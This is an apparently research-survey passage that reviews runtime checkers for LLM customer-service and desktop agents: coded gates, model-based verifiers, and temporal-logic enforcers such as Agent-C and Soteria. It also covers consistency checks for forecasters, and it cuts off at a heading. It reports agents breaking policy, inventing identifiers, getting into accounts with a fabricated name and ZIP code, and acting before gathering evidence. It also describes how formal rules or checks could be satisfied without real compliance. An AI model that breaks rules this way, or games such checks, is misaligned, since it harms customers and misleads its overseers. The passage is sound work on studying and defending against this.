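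In one task, a customer wants to cancel a booking that is too old to cancel and lies about when it was made. The agent accepts this and calls the cancellation tool with the reservation number. Before the tool runs, the gate looks up the reservation and applies the rule to the booking time in the database, not the time the customer gave. The reservation doesn't qualify, so the gate rejects the call. The agent receives the reason for the rejection instead of the tool's usual result, and can then refuse the request or hand the customer to a person. Agents passed this task in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

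The gates fail open if they crash, which the researchers chose so that faulty gates would not block legitimate requests.

### What the gates changed

GPT-4o-mini attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without them. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs without the gates (29.6%) and in 105 with them (42.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 21 percentage points. A repeat with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent was also more consistent with the gates, passing 13 tasks on all five attempts, up from 4 without them.

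Most of the gain came from the tasks where the gates rejected something. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on those 26 tasks, and from 46.7% to 51.7% on the other 24, where the increase could easily be chance. Two-thirds of the runs with gates failed even on the 26 tasks, because a rejection stops one wrong change but the agent still has to find the right one. On one task, a gate repeatedly rejected the agent's changes, and the agent failed all five attempts.

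Reddy and colleagues then audited each of the four gates in the main set and a fifth they had tested but left out. They counted a rejection as correct if the task's annotated solution did not include the blocked change.

| Gate | Right rejections | Wrong rejections | Precision of rejections | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Reading | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
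| Baggage | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy (not in the main set) | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, blocking changes that the correct solution required. Because it is ordinary code, it would block them every time. A programmer can mistranslate a policy just as a language model can. The precision figures don't cover forbidden changes that the gates let through, and the audit did not count these.

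The researchers credit nearly all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation gate, but the last column is only weak evidence for this. Removing that gate lowered the result by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others improved it. A smaller set of gates might therefore work better, and it is less clear than the paper suggests which gate produced the improvement.

With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers did not repeat this test, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, so the true gain could be close to zero. The stronger model still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs that used them.

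Two further tests support the idea that gates help only where tools allow violations. The retail tools already check many of the rules. On eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 when gates were added, mainly because a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. On a separate benchmark of tool calls, where bad calls usually return errors, a gate rejected no calls in 200 tasks. An airline that controls its own tools could put the cancellation rule inside the cancellation tool.

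The study's main weakness is that the researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had when they wrote the gates. The result was stable across new random seeds on those 50 tasks, but that does not show the gates would work on others. The gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and was 30 points on eight tasks selected for their many violations. The researchers also did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have helped as much. Stronger wording could not help with the lying customer, because the agent there is wrong about the facts rather than the rule, but it might prevent other violations. Part of the improvement may also come from the reason the agent receives when an action is rejected, rather than from the block itself.

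### A language model as the checker

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check each action. They compared three designs on the original τ-bench tasks. In the simplest, a model calls the tools directly. In the second, the same model plays three roles: a planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call or reply, and a checker approves or rejects it. The third design adds the policy's rules to the checker's instructions.

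After a rejection, the actor receives the reason and tries again. If the checker rejects three proposals in a row, the third one runs anyway, so this arrangement also fails open, although only 28 episodes reached that point.

The researchers ran all 165 tasks three times with each design, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, for a total of 2,970 episodes. A separate program then audited the logs for three kinds of violation: changing a record before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, and using made-up data or identifiers. An episode counted as a safe success if the final database was correct and the audit found no violation.

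In one episode, the customer tells the same kind of lie as in the gate experiment's task. They say they booked ten hours ago and want a full refund, but the database shows an older basic economy booking with no insurance. The agent starts to process the refund anyway, and the checker rejects the step because the policy doesn't allow it. The agent explains the refusal, and when the customer insists, it correctly hands the case to a person.

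The checker did best with GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where it stopped 94.1% of the proposed actions that broke the rules. Safe success remained very low. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of episodes with a correct final database, and the second is the share that were also safe.

| Agent and tasks | No checker | Checker without the policy | Checker with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
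| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success was just as low without a checker, and adding one did not reduce it in any row. For GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, it rose from 1 episode in 150 to 8 or 7. The study shows that the checker failed to make these agents safe and useful, but it does not show that checking every action made them less able to finish their work.

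### Why so few episodes counted as safe

The audit reports made-up identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, and they account for most of the violations. The checker stops 94.1% of bad proposals, and both figures can hold because the checker and the audit applied different standards. The checker's published instructions are to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. In the paper's main example of a made-up identifier, a customer hesitates to share personal details, so the agent searches for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345 and gets into an account. That episode had no checker, but a checker following those instructions would have approved the search.

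The audit may also be too strict. It found a violation in nearly every episode, so it could be flagging some legitimate behaviour. The researchers validated its labels only against those of GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models they were testing.

Sah and colleagues emphasise how rarely the agents recovered after a rejection, with recovery rates from 21% on the airline tasks down to almost zero on the retail tasks. But the near-zero rate comes from only three safety rejections, and it is more useful to compare all the episodes with a checker. The agents reached the correct final database in 18.7% of the episodes that had a rejection but no tool error, and in 21.3% of those that had neither. This difference is small, so the low recovery rates mostly reflect how bad these models were at the tasks. In episodes with both a rejection and a tool error, the success rate fell to 7.7%.

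The designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the simple agent. For GPT-OSS-20B on an airline task, the average rose from about 32,500 to 90,100 with the policy-aware checker. Some of the increase came from the planner, which the simple agent also lacked, so checking alone added fewer tokens than these figures suggest. The coded gates added no model calls.

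### Why the two experiments disagree

The two groups measured success differently. Reddy and colleagues checked only the final database, so their 42% may include runs in which the agent never asked the customer for consent. Nobody has audited those runs by the stricter standard. But the difference in measurement can't explain the whole gap. Judged by the final database alone, the policy-aware checker raised success on the airline tasks by 0.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and lowered it by 3.4 points for GLM-4-9B, while the gates raised it by 12.4 points.

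A gate applies one fixed rule to the booking in the database, while the model-based checker judges from text and can misread both the rule and the facts. Sah and colleagues report that the checker sometimes confused tools that look up a customer with tools that change a record. In principle, the checker can catch violations that a gate on database state can't, such as a missing confirmation, because the customer's consent appears only in the conversation. For made-up identifiers, however, the researchers recommend, but did not test, a coded gate that rejects any identifier not found in an earlier tool result.

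The agents and test conditions also differed. GPT-4o-mini worked on a corrected version of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 playing the customer, while the other two agents worked on the original tasks with a much smaller model as the customer. Blocking an agent's mistakes helps little if the agent cannot do the task. With so many differences, the experiments don't establish that code is a better checker than a model. A fair comparison would test both kinds of checker on the same agent and the same tasks, and score the runs by both standards.

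### Right outcome, missing evidence

When an agent breaks procedure but reaches the right outcome, whether the lapse matters depends partly on the other checks in place. If a gate enforces the whole refund rule, an agent that forgets to look something up can do little damage, because the gate will stop a refund that isn't due. If no gate covers the rule, an agent that issues a refund without checking can be right only by luck.

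Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, measured how often agents get the right result by luck. In their example, an agent that must refund a duplicate charge can refund the right charge in the right amount without first establishing that it is a duplicate. Comparing final databases would not reveal the problem. Their benchmark therefore checks that the agent obtained the required facts about the right charge before it acted. Looking up a different charge doesn't count, even if the amounts match.

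The researchers tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two software setups. On tasks that called for a single action, agents acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. Once an agent had the evidence, it acted correctly 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and software. In another test, the researchers removed a decisive record from 43 cases, and three agents still acted in about half of them.

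The same models were much better at judging an action that someone else proposed. Three setups reached at least 95% when they only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action, but at most 52% when they had to investigate and act on the same cases themselves. This gives some hope for model-based checkers, if they are given the relevant evidence.

### Good judgements, little effect: OSGuard

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested model-based checkers on agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. They first asked several models to classify 324 single actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. People had labelled the actions using the same information. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, classifying 79.9% of them correctly.

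They then had Gemini check each action by an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before it ran, on 45 tasks with a hidden hazard. One task is to delete the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The researchers added other entries, so an agent that clears everything completes the task but destroys data it should have kept. They used only tasks whose original versions the agent could complete, which avoids the main problem in the experiment by Sah and colleagues.

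| | No checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after three rejected proposals | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The checker made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe one. It also stopped one run that had been safe without it. With only 45 tasks and such small changes, the checker may provide a modest benefit or none.

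The high score on single actions was misleading because many of those actions were easy to classify. Gemini correctly classified every action from ordinary desktop tasks, but only half of those from tasks with hidden hazards. The hazards that mislead the agent seem to mislead the checker too. Unlike the checker in the airline study, this one ended the run after three rejections instead of letting the last proposal through, so its handling of repeated rejections doesn't explain its small effect.

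### How strong the evidence is

In the abstract of their review, Dantas and colleagues report that in the experiment by Sah and colleagues, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely and correctly in most settings, "because agents found other unsafe routes". The numbers match the original paper, though the 94% comes from one model on the retail tasks. The explanation doesn't hold up, because safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a checker. The agents also made up identifiers in those runs, so blocking did not cause this. Sah and colleagues mostly blame the agents' failure to find any acceptable alternative after a rejection. They use "verifier tax" to mean the added length and computation, while the review applies it to the shortage of safe completions.

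Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication. They rated the field's nine main claims using GRADE, a scale for the certainty of evidence. They gave two claims a Moderate rating and seven the lowest rating, Very Low, which they take to mean that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures.

A single reviewer chose the review's 38 studies. In September 2026, three of its authors repeated the search and screened the results separately. They largely agreed on which studies to include, but the new search found only 13 of the original 38. It also found 11 studies that all three judged eligible but the review had left out, 10 of which were available before the first search. The omitted studies include GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, which both use models to check the actions of other agents.

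## Checking the order of actions: Agent-C and verified plans

The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to identify the customer, by email or by name and ZIP code, before it does anything else. A gate that checks only the proposed call and the database can't enforce this rule, because a call to open order W101 and the database are the same whether or not the agent has identified the customer. Like the reading gate in the airline experiment, a gate for this rule needs a record of the agent's earlier calls.

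Programmers can enforce one such rule by hand, for example by setting a flag after a successful customer lookup and having the gate check it. With dozens of rules, this code becomes hard to maintain and prone to errors, so several research groups have designed languages for writing rules about agents, along with programs that enforce them.

### AgentSpec: trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language that developers can add to existing agent software. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. Their introductory example covers bank transfers:

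```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to transfer money, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a relative of the user. If not, it asks the user to approve the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or make the language model reconsider. Rules may also run when a task ends or the surroundings change, such as when a self-driving car detects a red light.

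Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agent. The rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and they kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario tested. Each check took milliseconds. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, caught only 87% of the risky code and kept the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios.

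AgentSpec's grammar can't express "earlier" or "later", so a rule can depend on the agent's past only if a programmer writes a condition, such as "customer identified", in ordinary code. When Agent-C's developers tested AgentSpec, a rival system, on τ-bench, it didn't reliably make the agent identify customers first. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the agent followed the policy in 84% of ordinary retail tasks under AgentSpec, compared with 38% without any check. However, Agent-C's developers wrote the AgentSpec rules for this test, and better conditions might have improved AgentSpec's results.

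### How Agent-C checks a call against the past

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, made order part of the rule language itself. Agent-C has a "before" rule, which allows one kind of call only if another kind came earlier, and an "after" rule, which requires a later call. For every call, Agent-C's trace records the tool, the arguments, the result and any facts from the database that the rules need. In simplified form, the rule on opening orders is:

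∀*t*: if tool(*t*) = open_order, then ∃*s* < *t* such that tool(*s*) is find_by_email or find_by_name, and output(*s*) = owner(*t*).

In words, the agent may open an order at step *t* only if a customer lookup at an earlier step *s* returned the owner of that order. A failed lookup or a lookup of a different customer doesn't count.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C writes the steps so far and the proposed call as logical facts, adds the rules, and leaves later steps unspecified. It uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If the solver finds one, the call runs. If the solver finds none or times out after two minutes, Agent-C discards the call.

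Suppose that this is the only rule and that a customer called Sofia Li asks about order W101. The agent makes four proposals:

| Proposal | Call | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | list_products() | A list of products | Allowed |
| 2 | find_by_email("sofia.li@exmaple.com") | "User not found" | Allowed |
| 3 | open_order("W101") | None, because the call never runs | Rejected |
| 4 | find_by_name("Sofia", "Li", "78260") | sofia_li | Allowed |

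For the third proposal, Agent-C looks up W101 in the database and finds that it belongs to sofia_li. The rule therefore requires an earlier step that returned sofia_li. The first step used a different tool, and the second failed because of a typo in the address. Nothing the agent does later can change those two steps, so the solver finds no continuation that satisfies the rule. Agent-C rejects the call and leaves it out of the trace. After the fourth proposal has run, the agent can propose opening W101 again, and the call will pass. A call to open another customer's order would still fail.

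Similarly, in one of the benchmark's tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B, running under Agent-C, first tried to open an order without identifying the customer. After Agent-C rejected this step, the model looked the customer up by name and ZIP code and completed the task.

For a single "before" rule, searching the earlier calls would give the same result. The solver is more useful when rules interact. If one rule requires an emailed receipt after every refund and another forbids emails to a blocked address, the solver will reject a refund to that address because no continuation could satisfy both rules. But the solver allows for any logically possible continuation, including one that depends on results no real tool would return, so an approved call can still leave the agent with no way to satisfy the rules.

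When Agent-C rejects a call from an open model, it can delete the generated text back to the name of the tool and sample again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. Providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the start. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it gives the model an error message to take into account at its next step. When Kamath and colleagues used both methods with Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, prompting again took about two-thirds more output and completed 36.5% of the tasks, compared with 42.1% for resampling.

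### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The tasks were 165 ordinary ones from τ-bench and 34 hostile ones that the researchers wrote, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one hostile task, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Without Agent-C, Claude tried to issue this refund, although the rule against it was in its instructions, and it broke at least one rule in 13 of the 17 hostile retail tasks.

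The results on the ordinary tasks were less dramatic. "Utility" here is the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
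| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Averaged over all 165 tasks, utility rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The paper's abstract gives higher averages, which don't follow from these figures. These gains don't show that the agents completed more tasks, because an agent that completes a task but breaks a rule gets no credit. Its utility rises if it completes the same task without breaking the rule. In all four rows, the share of tasks with a violation is larger than the gain in utility, so this effect could explain the whole gain. The smaller models improved much more, with Qwen3-32B rising from 25.5% to 53.3% on the retail tasks.

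Kamath and colleagues measured the 100% conformance by analysing each trace after the run, but they don't state which rules they applied. If they applied the rules that Agent-C enforces, the design guaranteed 100% for every run that ended normally, and the result confirms only that the software works. They also tried rules that Claude had written from the policy, and Qwen3-8B had the same conformance and utility as with their own hand-written rules. That would be a useful cross-check if they judged those runs by the hand-written rules, but they don't specify this either.

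An agent can follow the formal rules perfectly and still violate the written policy. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The condition printed in the paper, which Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation, accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the customer has such a card, so only another rule or the refund tool could catch an invented one.

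The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent before any change to an order. Agent-C represents consent with an extra tool, action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. An agent could therefore satisfy the rule by calling this tool without asking the customer.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, offer some evidence on how much a formal policy can miss. They wrote their policy in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that their checker allows a call only when the policy does. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to verify, and this proof meets that requirement for the part that makes the decision. The proof doesn't cover the program that reads the facts from the database. LeanGuard also gets consent by having the customer confirm the exact action on a screen that the agent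 doesn't control.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with LeanGuard they carried out none. The researchers also had a language model judge the runs against the full written policy. It found violations in 9.7% of the unguarded runs and in 5.6% of those with LeanGuard, or 6.5% when LeanGuard also gave the agent its reason for rejecting a call. The judge makes mistakes and was one of the five models under test, so these figures are rough. But they suggest a system with no formal violations can still break its written policy fairly often.

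The same experiment supports the less favorable explanation of Agent-C's gains. Sankar and colleagues counted any completed task as a success, even if the agent broke a rule. By that measure, LeanGuard didn't improve the success rate, which went from 72.7% to 70.9% with explanations and to 68.9% without them.

A strict enough policy can also prevent violations by blocking most legitimate work. In a separate test of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The policy in that test let agents read data but not change anything, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

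### Rules that no monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

Some rules about order cannot be enforced by any monitor of this kind. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop it. A safety property is a rule for which every violation happens within a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it.

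"Never refund before identification" is a safety property. Once the agent has paid a refund without identifying the customer, no later step can undo the violation, but a monitor can prevent it by refusing the payment. "Every request is eventually answered" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the agent may still answer at the next step. If the monitor stops the agent after an hour, it may cut off a run that was about to satisfy the rule, but if it never stops the agent, it lets through runs in which the answer never comes. The monitor can't distinguish the two kinds of run because the steps so far are the same in both.

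A deadline makes the second rule checkable. If the agent must answer every request within ten minutes, the monitor can detect a violation as soon as the time runs out. It can then raise an alarm or pass the request to a person, but stopping the agent won't produce an answer. If the deadline is a number of actions, such as "answer before making five more tool calls", the monitor can refuse the fifth call if the agent hasn't answered. That gives the agent a reason to answer, although it may still do nothing.

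This limit applies to Agent-C's "after" rules. Its documentation gives the example of an agent that must close every file it opens. While the run continues, a later step could still close the file, so the solver never reports a violation. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an "end" event to the trace and runs the solver again. If a file is still open, Agent-C records that the run ended in error. Its guarantee covers only runs that end without such an error.

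### Soteria: checking the plan first

If an agent commits to a plan, a checker can examine the planned steps as well as the completed ones. For example, if one step writes a file, the checker can determine whether every path from that step to the end of the plan includes a step that reads the file back.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *SOTERIA*. To prepare it for each business, a language model drafts formal rules from the policy, along with a contract for each tool that states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. People then correct the drafts, which took the researchers a few hours per benchmark. The result was 24 rules for the τ²-bench airline, 33 for the retailer and 41 for a set of office and programming tasks called Toolathlon.

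For each request, a language model writes a plan as a flowchart, with tool calls as steps and conditions at the branches. Before the agent makes any call, a program verifier called Dafny checks that every call respects the tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the plan is to look it up, work out how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if it was within 24 hours. The airline also forbids cancellation once the customer has taken any of the flights. The plan doesn't check for this, so the verifier rejects it and reports the broken rule.

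The planner has eight chances to repair a rejected plan. Ready-made plans for common procedures, such as cancellations and refunds, make this easier. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed when the planner could use ready-made plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself. If no plan passes in full, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

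The proof covers only the plan. The language model that carries out the plan may depart from it, so Soteria also checks each call at runtime, using a monitor that searches the trace directly, without a solver. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan, which shows only the steps that remain. For example, when the database shows that the customer booked 26 hours ago, the branch leading to cancellation disappears. This is meant to help agents find an acceptable alternative, which they often fail to do after a block.

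Soteria checks "eventually" rules twice. The verifier checks that every completed path through the plan includes the required step, and the monitor checks the actual trace at the end of the task.

### How much the plan helps

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks and compared it with an unguarded agent and three rival systems, including AgentSpec but not Agent-C. Soteria had no violations and completed 46.9% of tasks, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The best alternative in each combination completed an average of 27.5% without a violation, which gives the claimed 1.7-fold improvement.

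As with Agent-C, a task counts only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. If completed tasks with broken rules are also counted, the best alternatives average 40.4%, and Soteria's advantage shrinks to about 1.2 times. On Toolathlon, the two Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than with no guard (9.3% against 16.3% for Haiku 4.5, and 18.6% against 30.2% for Opus 4.6).

Some of the rules also penalise agents for their method. One requires agents to call a particular tool to check whether the customer has already flown, so an agent that worked this out correctly from the reservation dates would still break the rule.

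The plans do seem to help in at least one way that doesn't depend on how violations are counted. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard often collected all the information it needed, then transferred the customer to a person instead of making the change. It completed 53.5% of the tasks without a guard and 90.4% with Soteria, where the plan specified the change to make.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. "Success" in this table means a task completed without a violation.

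| Components | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| With verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With ready-made plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| With the runtime monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Verifying the plan added little by itself, and the largest gains came with the runtime monitor. The plan may still have helped agents recover after the monitor blocked them, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because it never used the full monitor without a plan.

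Most of these results come from a single attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing the planner three repairs instead of eight to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Planning costs more in conversations, because Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost $0.125 with Soteria and $0.031 with no guard. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria was usually cheaper than an unguarded agent.

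### What the guarantee assumes

He and colleagues define conformance by the same rules that Soteria enforces, so Soteria was bound to score 100%. They corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, but mistakes may remain. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the published formula accepts either amount in both cases. The published formula for identifying a retail customer requires only that the agent called a lookup tool earlier, so it would accept an agent that had failed to identify the customer. The researchers abbreviate some formulas in print, so their program may check more than this.

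Verifying plans also depends on the tools behaving as their contracts specify. Soteria checks each result against the contract and aborts the run if the result violates it, but by then the tool has acted. Plans can't contain loops, and the verifier may run out of time on a complicated plan.

Agent-C's guarantee also holds only if no other program changes the data while Agent-C is working. In a real shop, a warehouse may dispatch an order after a check finds it cancellable but before the agent cancels it. LeanGuard attaches a version number to the facts behind each decision and ties a customer's consent to that version.

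## Checking whether answers and models agree: forecasting questions and shared errors

Agent-C and Soteria compare an agent's actions with written rules, but many questions have no rule or known answer to compare with. If a language model estimates how likely a government is to fall by 2028, it may be years before anyone can score the estimate. A consistency check can test it today by asking the model a related question. If the model gives 70% for the government falling and 50% for it surviving, at least one figure must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

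### Ten checks on forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces such related questions automatically. The researchers took 242 questions from two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions were about events after the tested models' training data ended, but the researchers knew the outcomes, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. They also released 3,000 checks on events up to 2028, whose outcomes nobody knew yet.

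GPT-4o combined the questions into related sets. For example, from "Will A happen?" and "Will B happen?", it wrote "Will both happen?" and "Will either happen?". A language model scored how relevant the questions in each set were to one another, to avoid unrelated combinations such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation, since these could make a consistent forecaster look inconsistent. The forecaster under test received each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

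Each set belongs to one of ten checks. One covers conditional probabilities. A forecaster who gives a party a 40% chance of winning, and a 50% chance of raising taxes if it wins, should give a 20% chance of both happening.

### Measuring inconsistency by a bettor's profit

Suppose the forecaster has to trade at its own probabilities. A contract that pays €1 if the government falls costs €0.70, and one that pays €1 if it survives costs €0.50. A bettor sells the forecaster one of each for €1.20. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the bettor owes €1 whatever happens and keeps €0.20. If the prices added up to less than €1, the bettor would buy both contracts instead.

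Economists call a guaranteed profit of this kind arbitrage, and philosophers call the set of bets a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use Bruno de Finetti's theorem that the probabilities given to a finite set of events are consistent exactly when no such set of bets exists. The size of the profit can therefore measure how inconsistent the probabilities are.

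The simple profit treats some very different mistakes alike. Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 10 points too many, while 89% and 1% add up to 10 points too few, so a bettor gains €0.10 from either pair. But giving 1% to something that should have 11% is a much larger error in relative terms. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a different market, in which a trader who moves a price from *p* to *q* earns ln *q* − ln *p* if the event happens. If the forecaster gives *a* to an event and *b* to its negation, the bettor's best guaranteed profit is

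*V* = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

*V* is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. It is about 0.010 for 50% and 60%, but 0.057 for 89% and 1%. For 70% and 50%, it is 0.043 rather than the €0.20 above, because the bets are different. A pair fails the check if *V* is at least 0.01. The calculation also produces a consistent forecast, whose prices the bettor should aim for. For 70% and 50%, these prices are about 60% and 40%.

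### A forecast that passes and is wrong

A forecaster who gives the government a 90% chance of falling and a 10% chance of surviving passes the check, because the figures add up to 100% and no bettor can guarantee a profit. The forecaster passes even if the government then survives.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On whether the government would fall, the consistent forecaster scores 0.81, while the one who said 70% scores 0.49 despite failing the check. One outcome doesn't prove that 90% was a bad estimate, but the check would still pass a forecaster who gave each of a thousand governments a 90% chance of falling and a 10% chance of surviving, even if all of them survived.

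Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several checks, including the one on negation. By my count, it would pass seven of their ten. It fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

### How well consistency tracked accuracy

The researchers tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Even o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from the forecasting websites.

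They then measured the correlation between each forecaster's average inconsistency and its Brier score. The table covers six of the ten checks. A positive figure means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What should hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
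| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no greater than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Or | P(A or B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

In the conference version of the paper, which has the same title, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) describe the correlation as strong. That description fits the results for the conditional check, but for the negation check, the simplest of the ten, the correlation was positive on one set of questions and negative on the other. With so few forecasters, some of these differences may be due to chance.

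Models that do well on one task also tend to do well on others. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures in the table. (A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical noise rather than profit, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.) All these correlations compare forecasters rather than individual forecasts, so they may help a buyer choose between two models, but they don't establish whether a particular forecast is right.

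Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues used the bettor's calculation to replace GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with consistent ones. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably on other checks or on the Brier score, which measures accuracy. They warn that a model trained to pass the checks might likewise learn to be consistent without learning to forecast.

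Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on stock prices. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 related events, such as the next return falling within a certain range. A program calculated the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked from betting at those probabilities, a measure on which 70% and 50% would score 0.10. The models' average scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Their Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

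Some of those models may have seen the actual returns in training, and a model that had memorised them would look both consistent and accurate. Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such leaks make measured accuracy hard to trust. Consistency can be measured without past outcomes, but the result depends on which questions the tester asks. Under Andrews and Sarkar's measure, adding questions can increase the measured inconsistency but never reduce it. When they added a relevant news headline to the prompt, the forecasts became less consistent.

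### Asking the same model again

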